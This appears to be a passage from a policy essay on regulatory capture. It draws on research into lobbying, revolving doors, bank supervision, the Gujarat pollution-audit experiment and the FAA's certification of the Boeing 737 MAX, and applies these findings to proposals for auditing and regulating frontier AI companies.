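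Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel (2024), in *Informational Lobbying and Regulatory Enforcement*, defend the other account. They point out that if lobbying helped firms avoid punishment, guilty firms would lobby the most, and a sensible regulator would investigate whoever lobbied. In their model, an honest regulator with limited staff still promises to go easier on certain firms that reveal their situation, either because they would do little harm by breaking the rule or because they have so little to gain from breaking it that a light check is enough to deter them. The regulator also does not investigate firms that would break the rule however closely it looked, because doing so would cost money without changing their behavior. These firms are close to "too big to regulate", since the available penalty is too small to deter them.

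They then examined 173 large US bank holding companies (firms that own banks) and their subsidiaries. They used the quality of corporate governance as a proxy for a company's ability to manage risk, which outsiders can't observe directly. Lobbying was associated with fewer penalties only where governance was good. Where it was bad, banks whose parent companies lobbied were more likely to be penalized. This doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the capture account, because badly run banks have the most to gain from buying leniency. However, governance is only a rough proxy for risk management, and well-governed banks may also be better at lobbying.

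Both studies look at the average bank that lobbied. A better test would focus on the cases that regulators dropped. It would compare banks that had equally bad inspection results and escaped a penalty, some after lobbying and some without it. If lobbying gave officials useful information, the banks that lobbied should cause no more trouble afterwards than the others, and probably less. If it persuaded officials to be lenient without good reason, those banks should fail more often. An agency could also have a random sample of dropped cases reviewed by officials who see all the evidence the bank submitted but have never dealt with the bank. If these officials would have penalized many of the banks, something other than the evidence influenced the original decisions.

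### Officials who later work for industry

In Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm might reward an inspector's silence with a future job. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, looked for a similar exchange at the US patent office, where the record is unusually complete. Examiners there decide whether inventions deserve patents, and most inventors apply through specialised law firms, which often hire former examiners at much higher pay. They linked more than a million decisions to the examiners who made them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners.

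Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The comparison accounts for some examiners being generous to everyone and some firms filing better applications. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical group, so examiners couldn't pick easy cases from a favourite firm.

An examiner might still come to like a firm because it files good applications, and join it for that reason. Several further tests make this less likely:

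- Examiners who later left for a law firm were also more generous to other firms in the same postcode as their future employer, where they might have hoped to find work.
- The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
- Examiners who later left favoured firms near their old university, an area where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference.
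- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

A tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern without any agreement, as Tabakovic and Wollmann stress. Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* therefore goes further than their paper when it presents the finding as proof of a quid pro quo. Tabakovic and Wollmann also don't conclude that governments should ban such moves. A ban might discourage talented people from becoming examiners, and the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder.

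That second effect also appears at other agencies. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite a 2015 study by deHaan and colleagues of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. It found that law firms that defended companies against the SEC tended to hire its harsher prosecutors, which gives an SEC lawyer who wants a private job a reason to be tough. Kempf's study of private credit-rating analysts found both effects in the same people. Analysts who later joined firms they had rated gave those firms slightly better ratings, but were more accurate overall. Studies of US bank examiners have generally not found capture, though Tabakovic and Wollmann note that these studies compared states or periods, not decisions about particular employers.

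*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that whether revolving-door moves are desirable depends on the agency. One likely reason is that employers see different things in different agencies. A law firm sees the examiner's name on every patent decision, so it can easily notice a favour, while a prosecutor shows skill by winning difficult cases in public.

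AI evaluators could face either incentive, since a company might hire the evaluator who finds the most serious flaws or the one who causes the fewest delays. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect favouritism because each examiner dealt with many firms and later joined only one. But if an industry has only five leading companies, an evaluator who might work for any of them has a reason to be lenient towards all of them, and comparing companies would not reveal that leniency.

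### How much more work a large firm needs

The best evidence on inspection comes from banking, where officials inspect firms continually, a practice called supervision. Rezende and Wu (2014), in *Effects of Banking Supervision*, noted that US federal bank regulators devoted more than 10,000 people and $2 billion to supervision and related work. The Federal Reserve's supervisors also record how many hours they spend on each bank, so researchers can study how the work grows with a bank's size.

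Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2016), in *The Economics of Bank Supervision*, estimated from these records that supervisory hours rise with a bank's assets to the power 0.62, for banks of equal risk. A bank with twice the assets receives about 54% more hours (2^0.62 ≈ 1.54). Liberty Street Economics' *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), a popular summary on the New York Fed's blog, incorrectly gives the increase as 62%, treating the exponent as a percentage. A bank four times as large receives 2.36 times the hours, compared with 4 times for four separate banks of the original size.

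This estimate, however, measures the hours supervisors spent, which may differ from the hours a large bank needs, since supervisors may deliberately spend extra time on banks whose failure would do the most damage. In the final version of the work, *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (2021), Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend separated the two, using data on about 770 bank holding companies from 1998 to 2014. They found that the hours spent rose almost in proportion to assets, so the early figure of 0.62 no longer holds for hours spent. But the hours needed to keep a bank equally safe rose much more slowly, with an exponent of 0.52 to 0.76 depending on the measure of trouble.

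To estimate the hours needed, Eisenbach and colleagues had to know how much an extra hour of supervision reduces risk. Supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The researchers therefore looked for banks that received more or less attention for unrelated reasons. For example, a bank gets fewer hours when other banks in its district need help, and some small, healthy banks get few hours in the year after an inspection because the rules require inspections only every two years.

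The table shows what the different exponents mean, with the work for a bank of the original size set at 1.

| What the exponent describes | Exponent | Twice the size | Four times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent, early estimate | 0.62 | 1.54 | 2.36 | 4.17 |
| Hours needed, judged by severe stress | 0.52 | 1.43 | 2.06 | 3.31 |
| Hours needed, judged by outright failure | 0.60 | 1.52 | 2.30 | 3.98 |
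| Hours needed, judged by low returns | 0.76 | 1.69 | 2.87 | 5.75 |
| No economies of scale | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 10.00 |

These figures can be applied to the agency of 200 inspectors, where fifty small companies occupied three inspectors each and left 50 for other work. With five companies, each ten times as large, and an exponent of 0.6, each company needs about 12 inspectors. That makes 60 in total and leaves 140. Exponents from 0.52 to 0.76 would leave between 150 and 114. Concentration therefore saves a lot of inspection work in banking, though less than it would if every company took the same effort regardless of size.

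Eisenbach and colleagues likewise conclude that breaking up large banks would significantly increase risk unless the supervisor got many more staff, and they see no sign that banks have become too big to supervise. Their finding covers only the effort of keeping a bank safe, not whether a government would dare to punish a large bank or let it fail. Diversification may partly explain why large banks need fewer supervisors for their size, since a bank with many kinds of loans can be safer to begin with.

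When supervisors are scarce, giving more attention to the largest firms leaves less for the others. After 2008, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half but shifted their efforts towards banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Adjusted for size and risk, supervisory hours rose by about 90% at those banks and fell by more than 20% at smaller ones. (The popular summary's figure of 65% for the large banks is again a logarithmic coefficient misread as a percentage.) Risk fell at the large banks but rose by more at the small ones, so average risk across all banks went up. Weighting banks by their assets makes the increase much smaller but doesn't reverse it. The shift may still have been sensible if the failure of a giant bank does far more damage than its size alone would suggest.

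### What closer supervision achieves

Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that doubling the hours supervisors spend on a bank cuts its chance of severe stress (failing or receiving one of the two worst ratings) in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. For the riskiest banks, the reduction is about 8 points. They also estimate that if the Federal Reserve had entered 2007 with the staff it had in 2014, banks would have been in distress about 10% less often during the crisis and its aftermath. By these estimates, a shortage of staff did measurable harm, whether or not any bank had captured its supervisor.

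Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) reached a similar result with a simpler method in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*. The Federal Reserve divides the United States into twelve districts, and supervisors in each one pay special attention to its largest banks. A bank in the top five of one district might rank much lower in another. Liberty Street Economics reports that a top-five bank gets 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than a bank of similar size elsewhere.

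Hirtle and colleagues matched these top-ranked banks with banks in other districts that were similar in size, complexity, market share and types of business. The top-ranked banks had 15% to 25% lower ratios of nonperforming loans (loans whose borrowers have fallen behind on payments). They also had steadier earnings, and they were as profitable and grew as fast as their matches. If close contact had mainly made supervisors lenient, the top-ranked banks should have been riskier.

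The comparison has weaknesses. The largest bank in a district may face less local competition and act cautiously to protect a valuable business, which would make it safer regardless of supervision. Hirtle and colleagues tried to allow for this but couldn't rule it out. They also could measure only the time spent on supervision, not its quality. But the general result doesn't depend on this comparison, because Eisenbach and colleagues found that more supervisory hours reduced risk when they used other sources of variation, including the inspection schedule for small banks.

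Eisenbach and colleagues roughly calculate that raising the supervision budgets of the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators by 1% would cost $47 million a year and save about $270 million in expected bankruptcy costs. However, the benefits of supervision can remain invisible for years. Byambaa and Hirtle (2020) found that the gap between top-ranked banks and their peers appeared mainly during recessions, so a legislature that judged a supervisor by results in good times might decide that it was wasting money.

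These results are compatible with Lambert's, because supervisors and lobbyists can both be effective. Lambert counted only severe formal actions, but most supervisory demands are informal and confidential. A supervisor tells a bank to fix its risk controls and checks that it does so, without issuing a public order. A large bank can therefore become safer under close supervision and still escape the penalties that a less influential bank would face.

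### From banks to AI companies

The finding that supervision takes fewer resources per dollar of assets at larger firms should partly apply to AI. If a company sells one model to ten times as many customers, inspectors don't need to study ten times as many models. But a new model with new capabilities may need a fresh examination even if the company's revenue hasn't changed. An AI agency's workload probably depends more on how often companies release new models, and how different those models are, than on the companies' size. Diversification is also less likely to help, because a flaw in one widely used model would affect all its users at once.

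Bank supervisors can also see afterwards which loans went bad and which banks failed, and so learn whether their efforts worked. AI regulators have incident reports and test results, but no measure as standard as the nonperforming loan ratio. An AI agency could double the hours it spends on a company without knowing whether the extra work reduced the risk of serious harm.

The estimates of lobbying's effects are harder to apply to AI. Lambert studied agencies that had been enforcing established rules for decades, while rules for AI are new. There are also thousands of banks, so a researcher can compare those that lobby with those that don't. But if all five leading AI companies lobby, there is no comparison group, and even a large effect on enforcement could go undetected.

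Closer supervision of a few companies may also move risk elsewhere. In *Stressed Banks?*, Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues (2020) found that banks cut back on risky securities and loans after the European Central Bank announced a large review of their assets. Nonbank firms, which no bank supervisor oversaw, bought the risk. In AI, customers might similarly switch from closely supervised companies to open-weight models because those models have fewer safeguards. An agency that studied only the five leading companies would record this shift as an improvement.

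## Experiments on who inspects and who pays

Unlike the lobbying studies, a field experiment changes only how firms are overseen. If officials randomly choose which factories get a new kind of inspector, any later difference between those factories and the rest probably comes from the inspectors. A fixed rota that sends different inspectors to the same firm allows a similar comparison.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

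Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran such an experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor that they choose and pay. The auditor is supposed to visit three times a year and take air and water samples. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so evidently many auditors were skipping measurements.

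The experiment covered 473 plants for two years from 2009. The old system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

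Near the end, the college staff also repeated measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73% just below it, but the repeat measurements showed 59% over the limit. The repeat measurements also didn't cluster just below the limit, which ruled out two explanations for the auditors' readings that didn't involve fraud: plants might have aimed for the limit, or a captured regulator might have set it where most plants would narrowly pass.

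Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to five or six in every 100 readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average reduction, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations if their readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters.

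This pattern probably arose because honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to punish the plant. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases when it found a plant at less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% when it found one above ten times the limit.

The experiment offers limited evidence about very large companies, because it studied small plants that the regulator was willing to punish. Each plant had less than about $2 million of capital, and in the year before the experiment the regulator had cut off the utilities of nearly one plant in ten. A company that is too big to regulate might receive honest audits and still not change its behavior.

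Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. The changes seem to depend on each other, because random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to cover the measurements, and raising the fee doesn't help much if nobody checks the work. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

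By a tentative estimate, the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. The regulator introduced random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study. It is less certain that the gains will last, because the experiment ran for only two years and the people doing the rechecks could eventually start colluding with the auditors.

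### Two examiners for the same bank

A US bank with a state charter has two supervisors, its state's banking department and a federal agency (the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation). Since the mid-1990s, the two have generally taken turns examining healthy banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. The bank can't choose whose turn it is. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Both sets of examiners apply the same rules and rate banks from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble).

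Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners. They made 62% of the downgrades overall, and the Federal Reserve made 73% of the downgrades at the banks it shared with the states. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, which partly reversed the federal decisions. The gap was widest in the score for a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. When it was the federal examiners' turn, banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans, but their lending did not grow more slowly.

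Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations for the states' leniency, which roughly match dependence, lack of capacity and influence:

- **Dependence** had the most support. When local unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 50% wider. State examiners were apparently reluctant to crack down on banks when local jobs were at risk.
- **Capacity** also mattered. The gap was narrower in states that spent more of their budget on training and had more experienced examiners.
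- **Influence** had no clear support. A state's general level of corruption didn't predict how lenient its bank examiners were.

These were mostly small banks, with average assets of $95 million to $160 million at the start. A government can therefore be lenient with an industry it depends on even when no firm in it is large.

State examiners were about 30% more lenient, relative to federal ones, towards a bank one standard deviation larger. One possible reason is that state agencies depend on fees that rise with a bank's assets, while the two federal agencies charge nothing for these examinations. But large banks also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily afford to switch regulators, and the data can't separate these reasons.

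The gap between state and federal ratings was about 40% wider in states where the bank failure rate was one standard deviation higher. Individual banks were also more likely to run into severe trouble if state examiners had previously rated them much more leniently than federal examiners had. The rota is strong evidence that federal examiners were tougher, but the link to failures is only a correlation, and a weak local economy could produce both lenient ratings and failing banks. In the abstract of its published version, *Inconsistent Regulators* says only that the inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

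A tough rating isn't necessarily accurate either. Repeat measurements were used to check Gujarat's auditors, but nobody can remeasure a bank's soundness in the same way. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) note that there is little direct evidence that bank examiners discover anything market participants don't already know.

Agarwal and colleagues also studied banks whose state and federal examiners switched from overseeing them together to taking turns. Their ratings became more generous than those of similar banks whose supervision hadn't changed. Adding a second regulator may therefore weaken oversight if its visits replace some of the stricter regulator's.

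### Moving inspectors on

The banks' rota alternates between agencies, but a regulator can also rotate individual inspectors, moving them to a new site before they grow too close to the people they inspect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this with the resident inspectors it stations at power plants. The Gujarat and bank studies provide only limited, indirect evidence on this practice.

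Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but false reports were still common. A time limit does little if the plant picks the next auditor, because auditors known for leniency still get hired. Nuclear inspectors don't depend on the plant for their next posting, so Gujarat's experience is little evidence of whether rotation works for them.

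Rotation also has a drawback, since each new inspector must learn the site. If that takes a year, an inspector who moves every three years spends a third of the time learning, compared with a seventh for one who moves every seven years. Duflo and colleagues accept that longer assignments may be better where a client is hard to understand, as a frontier AI company surely is.

Neither study tests a cooling-off period, which bars departing officials from working for the firms they regulated for a set time. The bank study hints that such a rule might achieve little in banking, because states whose examiners more often moved to financial firms were tougher than other states. The researchers interpret such moves as a sign of skill. But they compared whole states, using career histories that examiners had posted online, so they could have missed favours to a particular future employer. The patent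 office study, which could match each decision to the examiner's later employer, did find such favours. Neither study shows how long a ban would need to last or how many good candidates it would put off.

### Private regulators for AI

Several proposals would have private organisations inspect AI companies. In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a "regulatory market", in which the government would set safety targets and license private regulators, and every AI company would have to hire one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which companies certified by a licensed body would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

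Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes such bodies under the name "independent verification organizations". In September 2026, California's governor signed laws that create a framework for these organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). An analysis by the California Assembly lists Fathom as the sponsor of one of the bills, SB 813, and technology trade associations among the bill's opponents. That opposition counts against the suspicion that the industry wrote the scheme for itself, though a company can still benefit from a law that its trade association opposed.

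Elsewhere the idea is less advanced. Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot, which Fathom welcomed, and two members of Congress introduced a national version in July, according to Fathom (2026).

Ball argues for several private regulators mainly because a single government agency is a monopoly and a tempting target for lobbying by AI companies, lawyers, hospitals, media companies and anyone else whose work AI threatens. Rival bodies could try different methods, and the government could withdraw one body's licence without stopping all oversight. Ball also expects private bodies to adopt new technology faster than a government agency would, and points to the underfunding of the US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips.

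The obvious objection is that companies will pick the most lenient regulator. Banks have done this. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a different federal regulator in 2007, after its existing regulators began to scrutinise its property appraisals and criticise some of its loans. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and has government authorise and oversee the private bodies.

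The argument and the objection both depend on who chooses the regulator. Suppose there are five private regulators. If companies choose, a company needs only one lenient regulator, even if the other four are strict. If the government assigns regulators at random, the company would have to influence all five to be sure of an easy inspection. Competition between regulators therefore protects against capture mainly when companies don't hire their own regulators.

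### How to pay a private regulator

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use a mathematical model to look for a way to pay private regulators that would keep them strict. In the model, thorough regulators cost more to run than careless ones, and companies can see which kind they face before deciding whether to cut corners on safety.

The simplest scheme pays a regulator a bounty for each violation it catches. Suppose thorough testing costs an extra $1 million per client and the bounty is $5 million. Companies that face a thorough regulator behave well, so the regulator catches no violations and loses $1 million per client. It then has good reason to become careless, and the companies stop behaving well once it does.

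Bova and colleagues recommend paying every private regulator unless the government finds that it missed a violation. If the payment is $2 million and thorough testing costs $1 million, a thorough regulator keeps $1 million. A careless one skips the testing and keeps the full $2 million, but its clients commit violations, and it gets nothing if the government finds them. With these invented figures, being thorough pays better only if the government would discover more than half of the violations that careless regulators miss. The government needs considerable expertise to do this, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, so private regulators don't solve the problem of an agency that lacks engineers.

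Rechecks like those in Gujarat would be harder to carry out for AI. Two teams that measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar results, but two teams that test the same AI model may honestly disagree. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A bonus for matching the second team's result could then reward auditors for using the most conventional tests.

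AI evaluators can also depend on a company for the resources they need to do their work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI paid for the processing, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). An evaluator that needs such support has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever provides it, though the payment doesn't mean OpenAI influenced the findings. The outside auditors promised in a White House accord with AI companies could face the same difficulty. Inspection can even be delegated to the inspected company's own employees, as some of it was at Boeing.

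### An audit market with five clients

The small number of frontier companies is a serious drawback for a market in auditors, though Ball sees it as an advantage because the law can keep track of so few companies without a large increase in the state's capacity. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms produced 340 reports, or about eight each. An auditor who lost a client over an honest report would lose about an eighth of that work. If five AI companies hired five auditors, each auditor would have one client on average, and losing that client would mean losing all its audit work. With only two auditors, losing a client would still mean losing 40% of the work on average.

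Evidence from credit ratings suggests that such stakes matter. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors to choose from. If only two organisations can test a frontier model properly, drawing lots between them adds little. But a regulator could still assign the auditor and set the fee, so that the company couldn't dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report. A compulsory levy on all five companies could fund the audits. In a voluntary scheme, a company that disliked its auditor could leave and take a fifth of the funding with it.

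## Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who came from outside firms, many of the people who check an aircraft maker's designs on the US government's behalf are the maker's own employees. This is an example of delegation, in which a regulator transfers inspection or approval work to the regulated firm or its employees.

The system came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. All 346 people on board died. The fullest account of how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the plane is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. It attributes the FAA's "grossly insufficient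 oversight" to regulatory capture.

The charge of improper influence came from both parties. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, working for a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times when the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

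### How the FAA delegates its work

US law requires the FAA to approve an airliner's design before the maker can sell it, and allows the agency to delegate the checking to qualified private individuals, which it has done for more than 50 years. Under the older arrangement, the FAA appointed each of these engineers itself. Many worked for the manufacturer, but each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency.

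In 2005, the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which took full effect four years later. Under ODA, the agency authorises a company as a whole, and at Boeing the company appointed and managed the individual delegates. An engineer with doubts about a flight-control system used to raise them with the FAA contact, but under ODA they go first to Boeing managers and advisers, who decide how to pass them on. The change was partly meant to reduce the number of enquiries reaching the FAA's experts. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that delegates used to expect to lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

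The FAA still issues the certificate and is responsible for determining whether a design meets the rules. It is supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and keep new or safety-critical ones for its own engineers. In practice, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018.

Boeing had about 1,500 delegates during the MAX programme. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff by one official count and 42 by another, or roughly one staff member for every 33 to 36 delegates. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and six of those were senior. The office covered five families of Boeing airliners and assigned two technical staff to each.

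### What the agency knew about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force the nose down during normal flight.

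Boeing learned early that this could be dangerous. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found that four delegates eventually knew of the test. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that any of them did.

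In 2013, Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe the software. According to the minutes, emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to present it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim, and a delegate agreed. Boeing later told the committee that the team had simply agreed to keep the name MCAS, but the minutes show that the name was for internal use.

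Meanwhile, the FAA was handing more of the certification work to Boeing. In 2013 it had delegated 28 of 87 tasks. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91, including system safety documents related to MCAS that it had at first kept for itself.

In 2015, a delegate asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing left the design as it was. In March 2016, the programme's managers approved a more powerful version, which could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time at low speed, compared with 0.6 in the original. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee couldn't tell whether the timing was deliberate.

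The FAA's engineers had therefore assessed a less powerful system than the one airlines received. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but its key certification engineers did not.

Later in 2016, another delegate asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly, after a test pilot had struggled with that. Boeing made minor adjustments, concluded that there was "no real requirement violation", and didn't tell the FAA. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

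The committee believes FAA specialists would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details. This is plausible but hard to prove, since Boeing's own engineers had the details and still let the design through. An outside engineer with no schedule to meet might have judged those details differently. Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules, so a design could clearly satisfy the procedures and still be deadly.

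### Pressure on delegates and on FAA engineers

In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the delegates who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two leaders of the MAX programme told the House Transportation Committee that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

FAA staff reported similar problems. In a survey of the agency's aviation safety organisation in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service said external pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the organisation's 7,147 members responded, so the results may overstate the discontent. Respondents also thought better of their immediate bosses than of senior managers, and 71% said their front-line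 manager supported safety.

Senior FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists in Boeing's favour at least twice, over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and over lightning protection on the 787 Dreamliner. Neither issue caused the MAX crashes. Managers can have good reasons to overrule a specialist, such as excessive caution, but the committee found that in some instances the designs appeared to violate FAA rules or guidance. These decisions are stronger evidence of influence than the opinion surveys, because the officials had the relevant information and still decided in Boeing's favour.

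### The 2020 act and the 2024 accident

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act required the FAA to approve newly selected delegates and prohibited companies from interfering with their work. It also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, and restricted delegation of critical systems until the FAA had checked the assumptions about how pilots would react. These provisions correspond closely to what went wrong with MCAS.

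Another provision gave manufacturers until the end of 2022 to get approval for any airliner without a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. The FAA had earlier excused the MAX from this requirement, accepting Boeing's argument that compliance would be impractical and costly. When two further versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were clearly going to miss the deadline, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the approval of the MAX 10 in October 2026 triggered new safety requirements across the MAX fleet.

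The inspector general concluded in February 2021 that "much work remains" to fix the certification process (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). Three years later, the ODA Expert Review Panel, which the 2020 act had created, reported on the delegates. It had reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted seven surveys, according to The Air Current. Some delegates told the panel that managers treated them differently and sometimes reassigned them (CNN, 2024, *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*). Boeing had made changes to deter retaliation, but it was still possible, for instance in salary decisions. The unit was also losing experienced people. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

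Boeing had another accident before the panel reported. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, which fills an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. Boeing workers had failed to install the bolts that secured the plug, according to American Machinist's *FAA Approves 737 MAX Rate Increase* (2025). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing. It also listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor, because the agency had failed to make Boeing fix repeated problems with how workers removed and replaced parts.

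This was a manufacturing error on an approved design, so better scrutiny of software would not have prevented it. The FAA limited Boeing to producing 38 MAX aircraft a month and increased its inspections.

### The criminal case

In January 2021, federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States because two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they immediately suspended the charge while Boeing met set conditions. Prosecutors have made similar agreements with large banks. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, of which only about a tenth was a criminal penalty and most was compensation for its airline customers.

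The agreement had two days left when the door plug blew out. In May 2024, prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July. A federal judge rejected the plea deal in December, partly because of its terms for choosing an independent monitor. In May 2025, under a new administration, the Justice Department instead reached a $1.1 billion non-prosecution agreement that required no guilty plea. The judge dismissed the case that November. He doubted that dismissal served the public interest but concluded he had no power to refuse it.

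Neither Boeing nor any individual has been convicted of deceiving the FAA. Prosecutors charged only one person, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

### How much authority Boeing has regained

The FAA has since loosened its restrictions in stages. It raised the production limit to 42 aircraft a month in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025) and had completed its review for a rate of 47 by May 2026, according to AviationPros. Boeing has also added a 737 assembly line in Everett, Washington. In late November, the company was still finishing an FAA audit that it had to pass before delivering planes from that line, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026).

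On 20 July 2026, Boeing regained the power to issue airworthiness certificates for all its MAX and 787 jets. These certificates are the final approval for each finished aircraft. The FAA had taken this power away in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787, although Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) links the loss to the 2024 accident. From 2025, Boeing and the FAA had issued certificates in alternating weeks. Over eight months, the agency found that production quality was similar whether it or Boeing issued the certificates.

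This resembles the rotation of state and federal bank examiners, except that here the stricter party found no gap. It's useful evidence that Boeing's inspectors weren't approving bad planes. But everybody at Boeing knew that the company's authority depended on the result, so the comparison can't show how the inspectors will behave once the FAA pays less attention. It also doesn't test the delegation of design work, where MCAS went wrong.

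The FAA appears to have kept more of the work of certifying designs for itself. When it certified the MAX 7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. The review took almost a decade, although staff shortages, design changes and caution after the crashes could each explain part of that.

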